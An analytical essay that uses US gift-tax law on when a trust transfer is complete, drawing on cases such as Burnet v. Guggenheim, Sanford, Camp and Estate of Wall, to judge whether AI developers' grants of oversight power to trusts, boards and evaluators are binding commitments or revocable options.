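# Revocable and irrevocable transfers of AI oversight: what the gift-tax test of a completed gift shows about developers' commitments

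## What AI developers hand over, and why revocation matters

Several companies that develop advanced AI have given outside bodies some power over their own conduct. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up a trust that elects directors to its board. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sits under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, that can stop a release. Developers also let outside evaluators examine their models. Anthropic explained its trust by pointing to ordinary company law, under which only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so directors lean towards stockholders' financial interests. Members of the public, whom a dangerous AI system might harm, have no contract with the company and no way to bargain with it. An outside body with no money at stake could partly make up for this.

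Now suppose the developer can take the power back. Has it committed itself to anything?

A hypothetical developer signs a contract that gives a panel of experts a veto over new models, and either side may end the contract on thirty days' notice. For three years the panel approves everything. Then it vetoes a model, and the developer gives notice, waits thirty days and releases the model. The panel only ever had the power to delay a release by a month. An observer could have learned this by reading the contract, but not by watching how the developer behaved during those three years.

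United States courts and the Treasury have dealt with a similar problem in gift tax for about a century. People often give property away but keep some right to take it back or send it elsewhere, which raises the question of when they have really made a gift. Much of the answer concerns trusts.

### Trusts, revocable and irrevocable

In a trust, a trustee holds property for the benefit of others, the beneficiaries, and must use it as the trust's terms direct. The person who puts the property in is the settlor (tax lawyers say "donor" when discussing gift tax, and American documents often say "grantor"). According to the IRS guide *Basic trust law*, the trustee takes legal title, which makes the trustee the owner on paper, but owes a duty to act for the beneficiaries. The settlor normally writes the terms and can give himself the power to amend the trust, cancel it, or choose the next trustee.

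Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, which means it has a stated purpose and no named beneficiaries. So there is no beneficiary to go to court if the trustees neglect that purpose. Delaware addresses this by letting the trust document name an "enforcer", a person with the right to hold the trustees to the purpose. If the document names nobody, a court can appoint someone.

*Burnet v. Guggenheim*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1933, illustrates the difference between a revocable trust and an irrevocable one. In June 1917 a New York man signed two deeds of trust, one for his son and one for his daughter. For ten years each child would receive part of the income from a fund of securities while the rest built up, and then the child would get the whole fund. The trusts were revocable because the father kept an unrestricted power to modify, alter or revoke them. He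 could take back everything except income that the trusts had already received or earned.

In July 1925, when the securities were worth nearly $13 million, he gave up the power, and the trusts became irrevocable. The children and the plan for paying them stayed the same.

In 1920, for example, trustees held a fortune in the daughter's name, and a deed set the date on which she would receive it. She could spend the income that had already reached her, but she could not safely plan around the rest, because her father could end the arrangement at any moment, "with reason or without", as the court put it. He may never have considered doing so, but until July 1925 her claim to the fund depended on his not changing his mind.

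### Why gift tax needed a definition

An important purpose of the gift tax, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sanford Estate v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1939), was to stop people from avoiding the estate tax by giving their property away before they died. The tax falls on the donor. The Treasury's rule, *Reg. 25.2511-2 Cessation of Donor's Dominion and Control*, describes it as a tax on the donor's "act of making the transfer", which applies even if nobody yet knows who will end up with the property. Taxing that act requires a date for it. With a revocable trust, that date could be the day the donor signs the deed or the day the donor gives up the power to cancel it.

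In the Guggenheim case, the father owed nothing if he had made his gifts in 1917, before Congress first taxed gifts in 1924, but about $2.5 million if he had made them in 1925. He argued for 1917, when title to the securities passed to the trustees. The government argued that what he did in 1917 was only preliminary. Justice Cardozo, writing for the court, reasoned that Congress could not have meant to collect the tax twice, or partly on one date and partly on the other, so the court had to pick one date. It picked 1925. He thought it would be harsh to tax a donor on the full value of a fund when nothing yet assured the children of receiving any of it, and people who had set up revocable trusts after 1924 had relied on a Treasury regulation that delayed the tax until the trust could no longer be revoked. A gift, he wrote, is not complete "until put beyond recall". Two justices disagreed because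 they did not think that giving up a power to revoke was a transfer of property.

The court based its decision on what the father had been free to do, not on his sincerity or the eight years he had left the trusts in place. Under the present regulation, too, the test is whether the donor has given up "dominion and control" over the property.

### What a developer can hand over

An AI developer that submits to oversight hands over powers more often than property. They fall into three kinds:

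- Custody of model weights. The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and whoever has a copy and enough computing power can run it, so a developer might place them with an outside keeper.
- The power to make or block safety decisions, either directly, as with a veto over a release, or at one remove, by choosing the directors who decide.
- The right to audit, meaning to examine the developer's models, records or safety work and to report on what turns up.

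Anthropic's arrangements involve at least two of these. Its trust generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the company filed to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing, in a passing remark, that the company will accept evaluators who work inside it. He reads it as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. Investors now have their own reasons to care who can overrule whom, and the press has noticed, judging by the headline of The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

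### Commitments and options

A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because the party that made it either cannot break it or would lose more than it gained by doing so. A retained option is a right, kept by the party that made a transfer, to undo it later if that becomes worthwhile. Before July 1925, the Guggenheim father had a retained option over nearly all of his children's funds, and to use it he would have had to do little more than sign a paper.

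Credibility in this sense depends on the size of the temptation. Suppose that breaking a promise to an oversight body would cost a developer $500 million in lawsuits, lost customers and departing staff. The promise is good against a $50 million temptation. If the body blocks a model that would earn $5 billion, the promise is worth very little, though not a word of it has changed. (The figures are made up. Real ones would be hard to come by, since much of the cost is reputation.)

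This is a particular problem for oversight, because an overseer is most useful when it refuses something the developer badly wants, which is also when the developer has the most to gain from taking the power back. A long period without conflict is therefore weak evidence that the developer will honour the arrangement under pressure, since there may not have been any pressure yet.

Keeping the option to change or revoke oversight isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith. When Anthropic announced its trust, it gave a sensible reason for keeping such an option: the design was an experiment, and people rarely get such things right the first time. It therefore let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. An irrevocable commitment may be credible and still lock in a badly designed overseer.

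### Between revocable and irrevocable

The law of trusts offers little support for treating every transfer as either a commitment or an option, for two reasons.

A transfer can be partly complete. Even while the Guggenheim father could revoke, the income already paid to his children was out of his reach, and the Treasury treated each year's payment as a gift made in that year. *Smith v. Shaughnessy*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1943, shows how finely a court can divide a transfer. A man of 72 put shares worth $571,000 into an irrevocable trust. His wife, who was 44, would get the income for life. If he outlived her, the shares would come back to him; if he didn't, they would go to whomever she chose in her will, or otherwise to her heirs. Both sides agreed that her income was a gift and that his chance of getting the shares back was not. They disagreed about what would happen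 to the shares if she survived him. The court held that he had given that away too, because he had no control over the shares and never would have unless he outlived a wife 28 years younger. The gift was complete except for the value of his chance of outliving her, which an actuary could calculate.

Justice Roberts, in dissent, complained that this called for "higher mathematics beyond the ken of the taxpayer". His complaint has more force for AI. A developer might promise evaluators a year of access that it cannot cut short, and keep the choice of whether to renew. It has plainly handed over the year, but nobody has a table of the odds that a developer will renew, as they do of the odds that a husband or wife will survive.

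The other reason is that "irrevocable" means less than it seems to. The IRS guide defines an irrevocable trust as one that, by its terms, nobody can modify, amend or revoke. State law is looser. In the D.C. Code's *Definitions*, a trust is revocable if the settlor can revoke it without the consent of anyone who holds an adverse interest, meaning anyone who stands to lose by the revocation. Other people, or the settlor with their help, may still be able to change a trust that falls outside that definition. PTM Legal's *How “Revocable” is Defined*, a law firm's commentary on the similar Florida statute, says that a trust is irrevocable if the settlor has no power to revoke it, even when its terms let somebody else revoke or modify it.

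A settlor can also change an irrevocable trust with other people's help. The Vermont Statutes' *Modification or termination of noncharitable irrevocable trust by consent* requires a court to approve changing or ending a noncharitable irrevocable trust, even if doing so defeats one of its main purposes, if the court finds that the settlor and all the beneficiaries consent. The Delaware Code's *Modification of trust by consent while trustor is living* (2025) allows changes if every settlor, every serving trustee or other fiduciary, and every beneficiary with an interest states in writing that they agree or do not object, unless the trust document rules this out.

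These rules still give a family trust considerable protection. After 1925 the Guggenheim father would have needed the agreement of his children, who stood to lose millions of dollars by giving it. A purpose trust has no such beneficiaries, so unless the document provides otherwise, Delaware law requires the enforcer's consent instead, if there is an enforcer. Whether an "irrevocable" purpose trust binds anybody may depend on who holds the few posts with the power to consent, and whether any of them would lose something by agreeing.

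### The limits of the comparison

The gift-tax rule applies to AI oversight only by analogy. It determines who owes tax on a transfer of property and in which year, and it has no legal bearing on whether an AI developer has bound itself. The comparison is worth trying because the two problems are so similar. In both, someone has formally handed something over, and someone else needs to know whether the giver also gave up control.

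The comparison with gift tax could fail in two ways. The Guggenheim court had to choose a single date because the government can collect a tax only once. People deciding how far to rely on a developer's promise don't need a single date, and can settle for "mostly" or "for the next two years". Property also has a price, whereas the power to elect a director may be worth nothing for years and then matter enormously during a week of crisis.

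Donors and developers also have different incentives. A donor who declares a gift complete usually has to pay tax on it, which discourages careless claims, whereas a developer can describe its oversight as binding without paying anything and may gain customers, recruits and the goodwill of regulators. The Guggenheim father is closer to the developers than most donors are, because he told the courts that he had made his gifts in 1917, when there was no gift tax and saying so would have cost him nothing.

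## How gift tax decides whether a transfer is complete

The current rule is Treasury Regulation 25.2511-2, *Cessation of donor's dominion and control*. The Treasury issued it in 1958, and the latest amendment, in November 2020, only added a sentence about savings accounts for disabled people. Most of its paragraphs deal with a particular power that a donor might keep.

A mother transfers shares worth $10 million to a trustee, who must pay the income to her son for life and then give the shares to his children. She keeps the power to cancel the trust. In the first year the trustee pays the son $400,000. Soon afterwards, when the shares have risen to $16 million, she signs a deed giving up the power.

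She makes no gift of the shares when she transfers them, because she can take them back. The $400,000 is a gift in the year her son receives it, since from then on it is out of her reach. The shares become a gift when she gives up the power, at their value on that day. Her gifts therefore come to $16.4 million. If the trust had been irrevocable from the start, she would have made one gift of $10 million, and neither the later income nor the $6 million rise in the shares would have counted as a further gift. (These are the amounts that count as gifts. The tax on them depends on the rates and exemptions for the year.)

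If she keeps some other power instead, the answer can change completely.

### The general test

Under paragraph (b), a gift is complete when the donor has "no power to change its disposition", whether for his own benefit or anybody else's. In *Robinette v. Helvering* (1943, reproduced by Tax Notes), the Supreme Court held that people had made completed gifts to recipients whom nobody could yet identify, because only events beyond the donors' control could return the property to them.

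If the donor has kept some power over the property, someone has to determine its scope from its terms. The Treasury gives the example of a trust in which the trustee may either pay the income to the donor or accumulate it. If the donor also keeps the right to decide in his will which of his descendants will get the property, no part of the transfer is a completed gift. If he keeps no such right and the property goes to a named person or that person's heirs, the whole transfer is a completed gift. The trustee may still pay the donor income every year, and the donor may expect it, but he cannot make the trustee pay.

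The result would be different if the donor could enforce a right to payment in court. Suppose the mother's trustee had to pay her medical bills out of the trust. Her medical needs would be an ascertainable standard, meaning a limit definite enough for a court to enforce. If her right to those payments were worth $1 million, her gift on the first day would be $9 million.

The donor's power to revoke the transfer doesn't have to come from the trust document. In *Commissioner of Internal Revenue v. Allen* (1939), a girl had signed a deed of trust two days before the gift tax of 1932 took effect. She was a minor, so the law let her disown the transfer until she came of age in October 1933. The court applied the Guggenheim decision and treated her gift as incomplete until then, rather than complete on the date of the deed.

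### The power to take the property back

Under paragraph (c), a gift is incomplete "in every instance" in which the donor can take the property back. This is the Guggenheim rule, and the facts of that case show that the donor's behaviour matters little.

The Board of Tax Appeals, which first heard the case as *Guggenheim v. Commissioner*, recorded that the father never received any of the income and never borrowed against the trusts. In 1921 he handed over the right to direct the investments. He had a much larger fortune of his own and no apparent need for his children's money. Although the money had been theirs for most practical purposes for years, the board held that the property was his until 1925.

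A dissenting member, Murdock, thought that the 1924 Act didn't cover the case, because Congress had written an express provision for trusts that the deceased could have revoked into the part on estate tax, but not into the part on gifts. When the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, Justice Cardozo conceded that the drafter would have done well to be as explicit about gifts. But he also pointed out that if the gifts were complete in 1917, as the father claimed, so was the gift of all the income that the trusts would ever earn, and the children could have gone on receiving it for years without any gift tax. Quoting an earlier case, he wrote that taxation is concerned more with "actual command over the property taxed" than with refinements of title.

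### The power to send it to somebody else

Guggenheim did not settle whether a gift is complete when the donor gives up any right to take the property back but keeps the right to decide which other people get it. The gift may seem complete, because he can no longer enrich himself and has only the details left to decide.

In 1913, Charles Henry Sanford set up trusts and kept the power to end or change them. In November 1919 he gave up the power to take anything back for himself, though he could still change the beneficiaries. He gave up that power too in August 1924, less than three months after Congress enacted the gift tax. The property was then worth $6,846,225, according to the Third Circuit's decision in *Sanford's Estate v. Commissioner* (1939), which the Supreme Court later reviewed. His estate owed $1,000,745 in gift tax if he completed the gifts in 1924, but nothing if he completed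 them in 1919.

The tax bureau first ruled that the gifts dated from 1924 and then that they dated from 1919. In April 1935 it told the estate that the case was closed. It reopened the case after another appeals court ruled for the later date in a similar dispute, and in October 1937 it demanded payment.

Meanwhile the government was arguing the opposite in a companion case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rasquin v. Humphreys* (1939). In December 1934 Humphreys had set up a trust that paid him the income for life and then passed the property to others. He could change these later beneficiaries, but he could not increase his own share. He paid gift tax on what they would get, then sued to recover it on the ground that he had not yet made a gift. The government argued that his gift was complete despite his power to change the beneficiaries, while arguing in the other case that such a power kept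 a gift incomplete. It admitted that it couldn't tell which rule would bring in more money.

The U.S. Supreme Court held in both cases that the power kept the gift incomplete. Sanford's estate lost, and Humphreys got his money back. Justice Stone's main reason was that the gift tax and the estate tax had to fit together. The court had already held that when a donor dies with a power to change beneficiaries, his death completes the transfer, and estate tax can apply then. If the transfer had also been a completed gift years earlier, it would be taxed twice.

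Stone gave two further, less technical reasons. First, the law made the recipient of a gift liable for the tax if the donor didn't pay. Under the rule Sanford's estate wanted, a beneficiary could pay the tax and then lose the property because the donor changed his mind. Second, gifts to charities were exempt, so under the same rule a donor could name a charity, escape the tax on a "complete" gift, and then replace the charity with his nephew.

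The estate objected that the court's rule would make the gift tax easy to avoid, since a donor would only have to keep some power over the beneficiaries. Stone answered that such a donor would escape gift tax, but the property would remain subject to estate tax at higher rates.

The rule was not obvious at the time. The Third Circuit said that, without the earlier appeals decision, it would have favoured treating a gift as complete once the donor can't get the property back for himself. The Treasury had adopted that test in 1936, but the Supreme Court refused to apply it to Humphreys's earlier trust because the test conflicted with the statute. The test survives in the California Code of Regulations' *Cessation of Donor's Dominion or Control*, which first requires "complete divestment" of control but then makes completion depend only on whether the donor can recover the property.

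Suppose the mother can't take the shares back but can move them from her son to any other relative. Under California's test she made a gift of $10 million on the first day, but under the federal rule she makes no gift of the shares until she gives up that power, when they are worth $16 million. The federal rule makes more sense from the son's position, because until then his mother can still give all the shares to his cousin.

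### Powers over timing, and powers with a fixed limit

Under paragraph (d), a gift can be complete even if the donor keeps the right to change the manner or time in which the recipient enjoys the property. Suppose the mother's trust were to last ten years, with her son receiving the income each year and the shares at the end. She keeps only the right to have the trustee save the income and hand it over with the shares. Her $10 million gift would be complete at the start, since her son gets everything either way.

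(The Third Circuit would apparently have disagreed. Its list of the powers that keep a gift incomplete included the power to prolong the recipient's wait.)

In the original version of her trust, where the shares go to her grandchildren when her son dies, the same right to hold back income would be a power to change the beneficiaries under paragraph (f), because income that the trustee saved would end up with the grandchildren. The donor might describe it as a power over timing, but which kind of power it is depends on who finally receives the income.

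The other exception is for a fiduciary power, which a person holds as trustee and must use for the purposes of the trust, if a fixed or ascertainable standard limits it. Paragraph (g) covers a donor who acts as her own trustee. Suppose the mother does this, and the trust document lets her spend some of the shares on her grandchildren's schooling. Her son loses the income from any shares she spends. She has still made a completed gift of the full $10 million, provided that she has no other power over the shares and does not benefit from them herself. Her son can go to court if she spends shares on anything other than schooling. If the document had let her spend whatever she thought best, a court would have had little to enforce, and the gift would have been incomplete to that extent.

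Both conditions have to hold. A standard that nobody can enforce leaves the choice with the donor, and so does a trustee's title without a standard. (Donors can also keep influence through their choice of trustee, which raises problems of its own.)

### Gifts that are complete in part

A donor may keep power over only part of what he transferred. In the Treasury's example in paragraph (c), a donor gives somebody the income from property for life but keeps the power to shorten that period. If he can shorten it without limit, the gift is incomplete. If he can't reduce it below five years, the income for those five years is a completed gift.

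If the mother could redirect everything except five yearly payments of $400,000, she would have made a gift of only those payments on the day of the transfer. Discounted at an assumed 5% a year, they would be worth about $1.73 million. The rest of the transfer would become a gift if she ever gave up her power to redirect it.

*Smith v. Shaughnessy* was a harder case because the donor kept no power, only a chance of getting the shares back. He had paid $71,674 in gift tax on the full $571,000 of shares, under protest, and sued for a refund. The trial court allowed the tax only on his wife's right to income for life, worth $322,423. The Supreme Court also allowed it on the remaining $248,577, less the value of his chance of regaining the shares.

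Justice Roberts, dissenting, had a more serious objection than the difficulty of the mathematics. He thought the majority had contradicted the Sanford decision, which found no gift where the donor could never get his property back but could choose who received it. Roberts saw no logic in then holding that a donor who might get all of his property back had given away nearly all of it.

The distinction does have some logic, which Justice Black explained for the majority. Sanford could have ended a beneficiary's interest "at any instant he chose", whereas Smith could only wait to see whether he or his wife died first. The U.S. Supreme Court saw abandonment of control as the essence of a gift by trust, and a donor can abandon control over property that may one day return to him by chance. The possibility of its return only lowers the value of the gift. Black also rejected the idea that a transfer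 could escape tax by being complicated. People in business put prices on interests just as "slippery and elusive", he thought, so these interests could be taxed too.

An official IRS example now applies the same method. If the mother stood to get her shares back by outliving her son, and an actuary valued that chance at $500,000, she would have made a gift of $9.5 million on the first day.

### Powers that need another person's agreement

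Under paragraph (e), a donor's promise to change the trust only if somebody else agrees does not help complete the gift unless that person has a substantial adverse interest, meaning a stake large enough that he would lose by agreeing. Otherwise the law treats the power as the donor's own. A trustee does not count as adverse merely because he is the trustee, since he loses nothing of his own when the property goes elsewhere.

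The First Circuit worked this out most fully in *Camp v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1952). In February 1932, four months before the new gift tax took effect, Frederic Camp put securities worth $416,132 into a trust. His wife Alida, who was 23, would receive the income for life, and the property would then go to his descendants. If he had none, his mother would receive the income for her life, and the property would then go to his half-brother, Ridgely. Camp could change or cancel the trust only with the agreement of either his mother or Ridgely.

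This did not help Alida. In 1934 Camp and Ridgely changed the trust so that, during Camp's lifetime, she would receive the income only while she remained his wife and lived with him. Ridgely had his own stake in the trust but no reason to protect hers. In December 1937 the two men changed it again, so that Camp needed only Alida's consent for any further change. The securities were by then worth $518,090.

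Camp argued that he had given everything away in 1932, before the gift tax took effect, while the U.S. Tax Court's *Camp v. Commissioner* (1950) held that he had done so in 1937. The First Circuit disagreed with both. It found no completed gift to Alida in 1932, because Camp could still take away her income with the help of someone who would lose nothing. The gift to her became complete in 1937, when he could no longer change her income without her consent. The parties agreed that a life income from the trust was worth $356,492, but the court left open whether to reduce this because she had to stay married to Camp and live with him.

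The other $161,597 was the value of what would go to other people after Alida's death. It was not a gift in 1937 because she had no more reason to protect those people than Ridgely had to protect her. In June 1946 Camp and Alida removed the power to make changes altogether, which completed the gifts to the others.

Whether the gift is complete depends on exactly what the second person can veto. If Camp had kept only a power to cancel the whole trust with Alida's consent, Alida could not have agreed without losing her own income, so in protecting herself she would also have protected the later beneficiaries. The First Circuit reasoned that in such a case the whole transfer is a completed gift. A power to amend leaves later beneficiaries less protected, because the donor can propose a change that doesn't affect the veto holder's share. The same court had made this point in *Commissioner of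 Internal Revenue v. Prouty* (1940), about a husband who received annuities from his wife's trusts. If she revoked a trust only in part and left his annuity intact, he would have no substantial interest in resisting her. In another of her trusts, his interests were so extensive that any change not in his favour would have hurt him, so his veto made the whole gift complete.

The table below shows the amounts these rules give for the mother's $10 million. It assumes her son's right to income for life was worth $6 million when she set up the trust.

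| Power the mother keeps | Gift when she transfers the shares | Gift when the trustee pays her son $400,000 | Gift when she gives up the power, with the shares at $16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | None | Nothing to give up |
| To cancel the trust alone | None | $400,000 | $16 million |
| To amend or cancel it with a friend's consent | None | $400,000 | $16 million |
| To amend or cancel it with her son's consent | $6 million | None | $10 million |
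| Only to cancel the whole trust, with her son's consent | $10 million | None | None |

The $10 million in the fourth row is the full $16 million minus the $6 million she had already given to her son. The First Circuit described the calculation for Camp's trust in the same way.

A son's consent counts even if he has never refused his mother anything. The First Circuit held that the donor "is taken at his word", because he has legally given away something that he can't recover without the other person's agreement. It compared him to a husband who gives his wife securities outright, which is a gift even if he is confident that she would hand them back if he asked.

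The court made an exception for cases where the other person has promised beforehand to approve whatever the donor proposes. The trust document then does not express what the two really intend, and there is no real gift. The Tax Court had found that Ridgely made such a promise to Camp. The First Circuit did not need to decide whether he had, since his consent was worthless to Alida anyway. The distinction is sound in principle, but it must be hard to apply within a family, where people can have a clear understanding without stating it.

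The First Circuit also left a question open. Before 1937, Camp could have cancelled Ridgely's interest with his mother's help, and his mother's interest with Ridgely's help, although each would have resisted losing their own. The court suggested that when a donor can choose between two people in this way, perhaps neither has received a completed gift.

Two people can also hold equal stakes without being adverse to each other. In *Pleet v. Commissioner*, two brothers put insurance policies on their father's life into a trust that they could revoke together. The Tax Court called their interests "mutual and reciprocal" and found that neither had a substantial adverse interest. If they had revoked the trust, each would have got back his own contribution.

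### Giving up the power

Under paragraph (f), the gift is complete when the donor's power ends, unless it ends because the donor dies, in which case the estate tax applies instead. Donors usually end the power deliberately, as Guggenheim and Sanford did, but it can also lapse without any decision by the donor. The Pleet brothers could revoke their trust only while their father lived, so his death in 1937 completed their gift.

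A donor can complete a gift by passing his power over the property to somebody else. In the Treasury's example, a donor acts as trustee for two beneficiaries and can change how much each gets. The gift becomes complete when he later has another person appointed trustee in his place, even if the new trustee has nothing to lose by favouring one beneficiary over the other.

This is consistent with the rule about shared powers. If the mother can redirect the shares with a friend's consent, she has made no gift, because nothing can happen unless she wants it and the friend has no reason to refuse. If she hands the whole power to the same friend and can't get it back, she has made a gift of $16 million, because the friend can now redirect the shares against her wishes or refuse to redirect them when she asks. The friend doesn't need an adverse interest in the second case, because the mother no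 longer takes part in the decision.

Paragraph (h) applies similar reasoning to gifts of shares. If a donor delivers a signed share certificate to the recipient or the recipient's agent, the gift is complete that day. If he delivers it to his own bank or broker to arrange the transfer, the gift is complete only when the company records the new owner in its books. Until then, someone who works for the donor holds the certificate, and the donor could presumably ask for it back.

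### Telling the tax authorities

These rules leave plenty of room for disagreement about whether a particular power keeps a gift incomplete. If a donor thinks it does, paragraph (j) refers them to a separate regulation on disclosure, which sets out when the government's time limit for claiming the tax starts.

The IRS usually has three years after a donor files a gift tax return to demand more tax, but there is no time limit if the donor files no return or doesn't adequately disclose the gift. The IRS's *Adequate Disclosure of Gifts* (1999) put the disclosure requirement into the regulations after Congress changed the law. A donor who doesn't report a transfer because he believes it is incomplete therefore risks the IRS deciding many years later that it was complete. He can start the three-year period by reporting the transfer as a completed gift, even if it later turns out to have been incomplete,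 but not by reporting it as incomplete.

The U.S. Tax Court (2023) applied this rule in favor of a man named Schlapfer. He had reported a gift on a return for 2006, with supporting documents. The IRS concluded that he had made the gift in 2007, a year for which he had filed no gift tax return, and that it could therefore claim the tax at any time. In 2019 it demanded $4,429,949 in tax and almost as much again in penalties, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS is time barred from assessing gift tax*. The court held that the 2006 return had disclosed enough to start the three-year period, even if it gave the wrong year for the gift, so the IRS was too late.

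## Control kept through the trustee or the trust document

A settlor can give up every power to cancel or redirect a trust and still control it through someone else who holds such a power.

Suppose the mother makes her trust irrevocable and appoints a bank as trustee. The bank may give her son or grandchildren as much of the income or the shares as it thinks best. The mother keeps only the right to dismiss the bank and appoint another trustee.

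### The power to dismiss the trustee

If she can appoint anyone as trustee, including herself, the estate-tax regulations treat the bank's powers as hers, because she could dismiss the bank and distribute the money herself. If she can appoint only another independent bank, it is harder to say what control she has kept.

From 1979 the IRS treated that right in the same way, until it lost *Estate of Wall v. Commissioner* in the U.S. Tax Court in 1993. In December 1979 Helen Wall had set up three irrevocable trusts for her daughter and two granddaughters, with a Wisconsin trust company as trustee. The company had almost unlimited discretion over payments. Wall could replace it at any time with another independent trust company, but never did. After she died in 1987, the IRS counted the trusts as part of her estate and demanded another $44,948.

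The IRS drew its argument partly from *Corning*, a 1955 income-tax case. The court thought that a trustee whom the settlor could dismiss without giving a reason "would probably accede to the grantor's wishes", and that if the trustee refused, the settlor would probably replace it with one that agreed. The IRS had pressed versions of this argument for many years, according to the law firm Milbank.

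The Tax Court held that influence of this kind was not enough. It relied on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Byrum* (1972), under which a retained right must be "an ascertainable and legally enforceable power". Wall had no right to tell the company whom to pay. The company would have breached its duty to the beneficiaries if it had made a payment only to please her, or had agreed before its appointment how it would use its discretion. The court would not assume a secret bargain between her and a reputable company. She might have wanted the power for an innocent reason, such as the chance that a beneficiary would move far away.

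The IRS was predicting how a trustee behaves when it could lose a client, and the court was deciding what the client could demand, so both may have been right. A beneficiary can sue a trustee who takes orders from the settlor, but would struggle to prove that the trustee did so, because a trustee with unlimited discretion could have made the same payment for honest reasons.

In *Estate of Vak v. Commissioner* (1992), the Eighth Circuit had already reached a similar result for gift tax. Joseph Vak put shares in a family farm company into an irrevocable trust in 1981, with his son and daughter-in-law as trustees. They could divide the property as they wished among the holders of 100 certificates, all of which Vak held at first. He gave away 50 that day and 23 a year later. The IRS argued that none of this was a completed gift, because Vak could replace the trustees with people "who would do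 his bidding". The court thought this an overstatement, because any new trustee had to be independent of him. It held that only the 73 certificates he gave away were completed gifts.

In August 1995 the IRS gave in. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 95-58* (1995) revoked the 1979 ruling and accepted that a settlor who can dismiss the trustee does not hold the trustee's powers, provided that the successor is not "related or subordinate" to the settlor. (The ruling describes Vak's gift as complete when he set up the trust, which is more than the court had decided.)

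The U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 672* lists the people who count as related or subordinate, unless they have a substantial stake of their own in the trust that would make them adverse:

- the settlor's husband or wife, if they live together
- the settlor's parents, descendants, brothers and sisters
- the settlor's employees, and junior employees of a company in which the settlor is an executive
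- a company in which the settlor and the trust together hold a significant share of the votes, and that company's employees.

For some income-tax purposes, the law presumes that these people will do what the settlor wants unless the evidence shows otherwise.

The wording of the trust document matters a good deal. In a private ruling on one couple's trusts, the IRS considered a clause that might have let the husband appoint himself or a related or subordinate person as trustee. If it did, he would have had the trustees' powers, and the property would have been part of his estate.

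The list does not include a lifelong friend, a cousin or an outside lawyer. So the mother could dismiss the bank and appoint the friend whose consent the law disregarded when the two women shared a power. If the friend resisted her wishes, the mother could replace her too. The law allows this because each new trustee would owe a duty to the son and grandchildren. Without that duty, the mother's right to keep replacing trustees would come close to a right to choose who gets the money.

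### Whom the trustee serves

In a revocable trust, by contrast, the trustee owes its duties to the settlor. The rule is in section 603 of the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Trust Code* (2000), a model law for states to adopt. Under Utah's version, the Utah Code's *Settlor's powers* (2025), the trustee owes its duties "exclusively" to the settlor while the settlor can revoke the trust and has the mental capacity to do so. The trustee may even follow the settlor's instruction when it contradicts the trust document.

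If the mother could still cancel her trust, she could tell the bank to pay a year's income to her nephew, and the bank could do it even if the document named only her son. Once she gives up that power, the bank owes its duty to the beneficiaries instead of to her. The trustee and the property may stay the same, but her instruction is only a request, and the bank would be in breach of duty if it followed it against its own judgment.

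Utah's version also covers a settlor who can revoke only with another person's agreement. The trustee may follow their joint instructions unless the other person is a trustee or has an adverse interest. This resembles the gift-tax rule, which treats needing the consent of someone with nothing to lose as little restraint on the donor.

The decision in *Wall* therefore depends on the trustee owing its duty to someone who can enforce it. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so the same reasoning would depend on how effectively the trust's enforcer could hold the trustee to its duty.

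### Keeping the votes

The settlor in *Byrum*, Milliken Byrum, put shares in three small companies into an irrevocable trust for his children in 1958, with a bank as trustee. He kept the rights to vote the shares, to block their sale and to replace the bank with another corporate trustee. Counting the shares he still owned, he could cast at least 71% of the votes in each company until he died in 1964.

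The government argued that he had indirectly kept control of the trust's income. He could elect the directors, the directors set the dividends, and the trust had almost no other income. When the companies paid no dividends, they kept the profits, which raised the value of the shares and benefited whoever would receive the shares later.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this by six votes to three. Directors must act in the interests of the company and all its stockholders, and each company had minority stockholders unrelated to Byrum who, like the bank, could sue if the directors didn't. A small company may also have no profits to distribute in a bad year. However much money reached the trust, only the bank could decide whether to pay it out and to which child.

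Justice White, dissenting, pointed out that in its first five years the trust received $339 in dividends on shares the IRS later valued at $89,000, a return of less than a tenth of one percent a year. In the sixth year, when Byrum died, the companies raised the dividend from 10 cents a share to $2 and paid the trust $1,498. White thought Byrum had been able to open and close a "spigot" on the trust's dividends. The majority replied that there was no evidence of what the companies had earned, and that insurance on Byrum's life could explain the increase equally well.

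Congress took White's side in 1976. The rule it enacted, now section 2036(b) of the tax code, treats a settlor who keeps the votes on shares in a "controlled corporation" as having kept the enjoyment of the shares, so they count as part of his estate (U.S. Code, 2011). A company is a controlled corporation if he owned, or could vote alone or with somebody else, at least 20% of the voting power at any time after the transfer and within three years of his death. Nobody has to show that he used the votes to help himself, or used them at all.

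The rule also covers indirect control. The IRS's *National Office Technical Advice Memorandum* (1999) notes that Congress meant to include a settlor who has an understanding with the trustee that it will vote as he directs. In that case, a man had moved shares into a family partnership and voted them there as a general partner alongside his brother. The IRS counted the shares as his, and believed it could have done so even if he had needed his brother's agreement for every vote. Greenleaf Trust (2026), a trust company, describes a father who names his attorney as trustee but makes himself "trust director" with the right to vote the shares for ten years. If he dies within the ten years, the shares go back into his estate.

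Congress changed the result for votes but left *Byrum*'s definition of a right in place for other powers, so the Tax Court could still use it in *Wall*. The two rules now look inconsistent, because the law disregards a settlor's influence over an independent trustee but counts his votes in a company, even though its directors also owe duties to other people. One difference is that the settlor casts the votes himself, whereas he can only hope that a new trustee will use its discretion as he would like.

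### Changing an irrevocable trust

A settlor may also be able to have the document rewritten. Vermont allows this if the settlor and all the beneficiaries agree, and Delaware also requires the serving trustees to consent. Vermont's rule comes from section 411 of the Uniform Trust Code, which other states have altered. North Carolina lets the settlor and beneficiaries change or end the trust without going to court. Maine requires a court to find that the change is in the beneficiaries' best interests. Illinois requires the consent of all the beneficiaries and doesn't let them end a trust that still has a material purpose to achieve.

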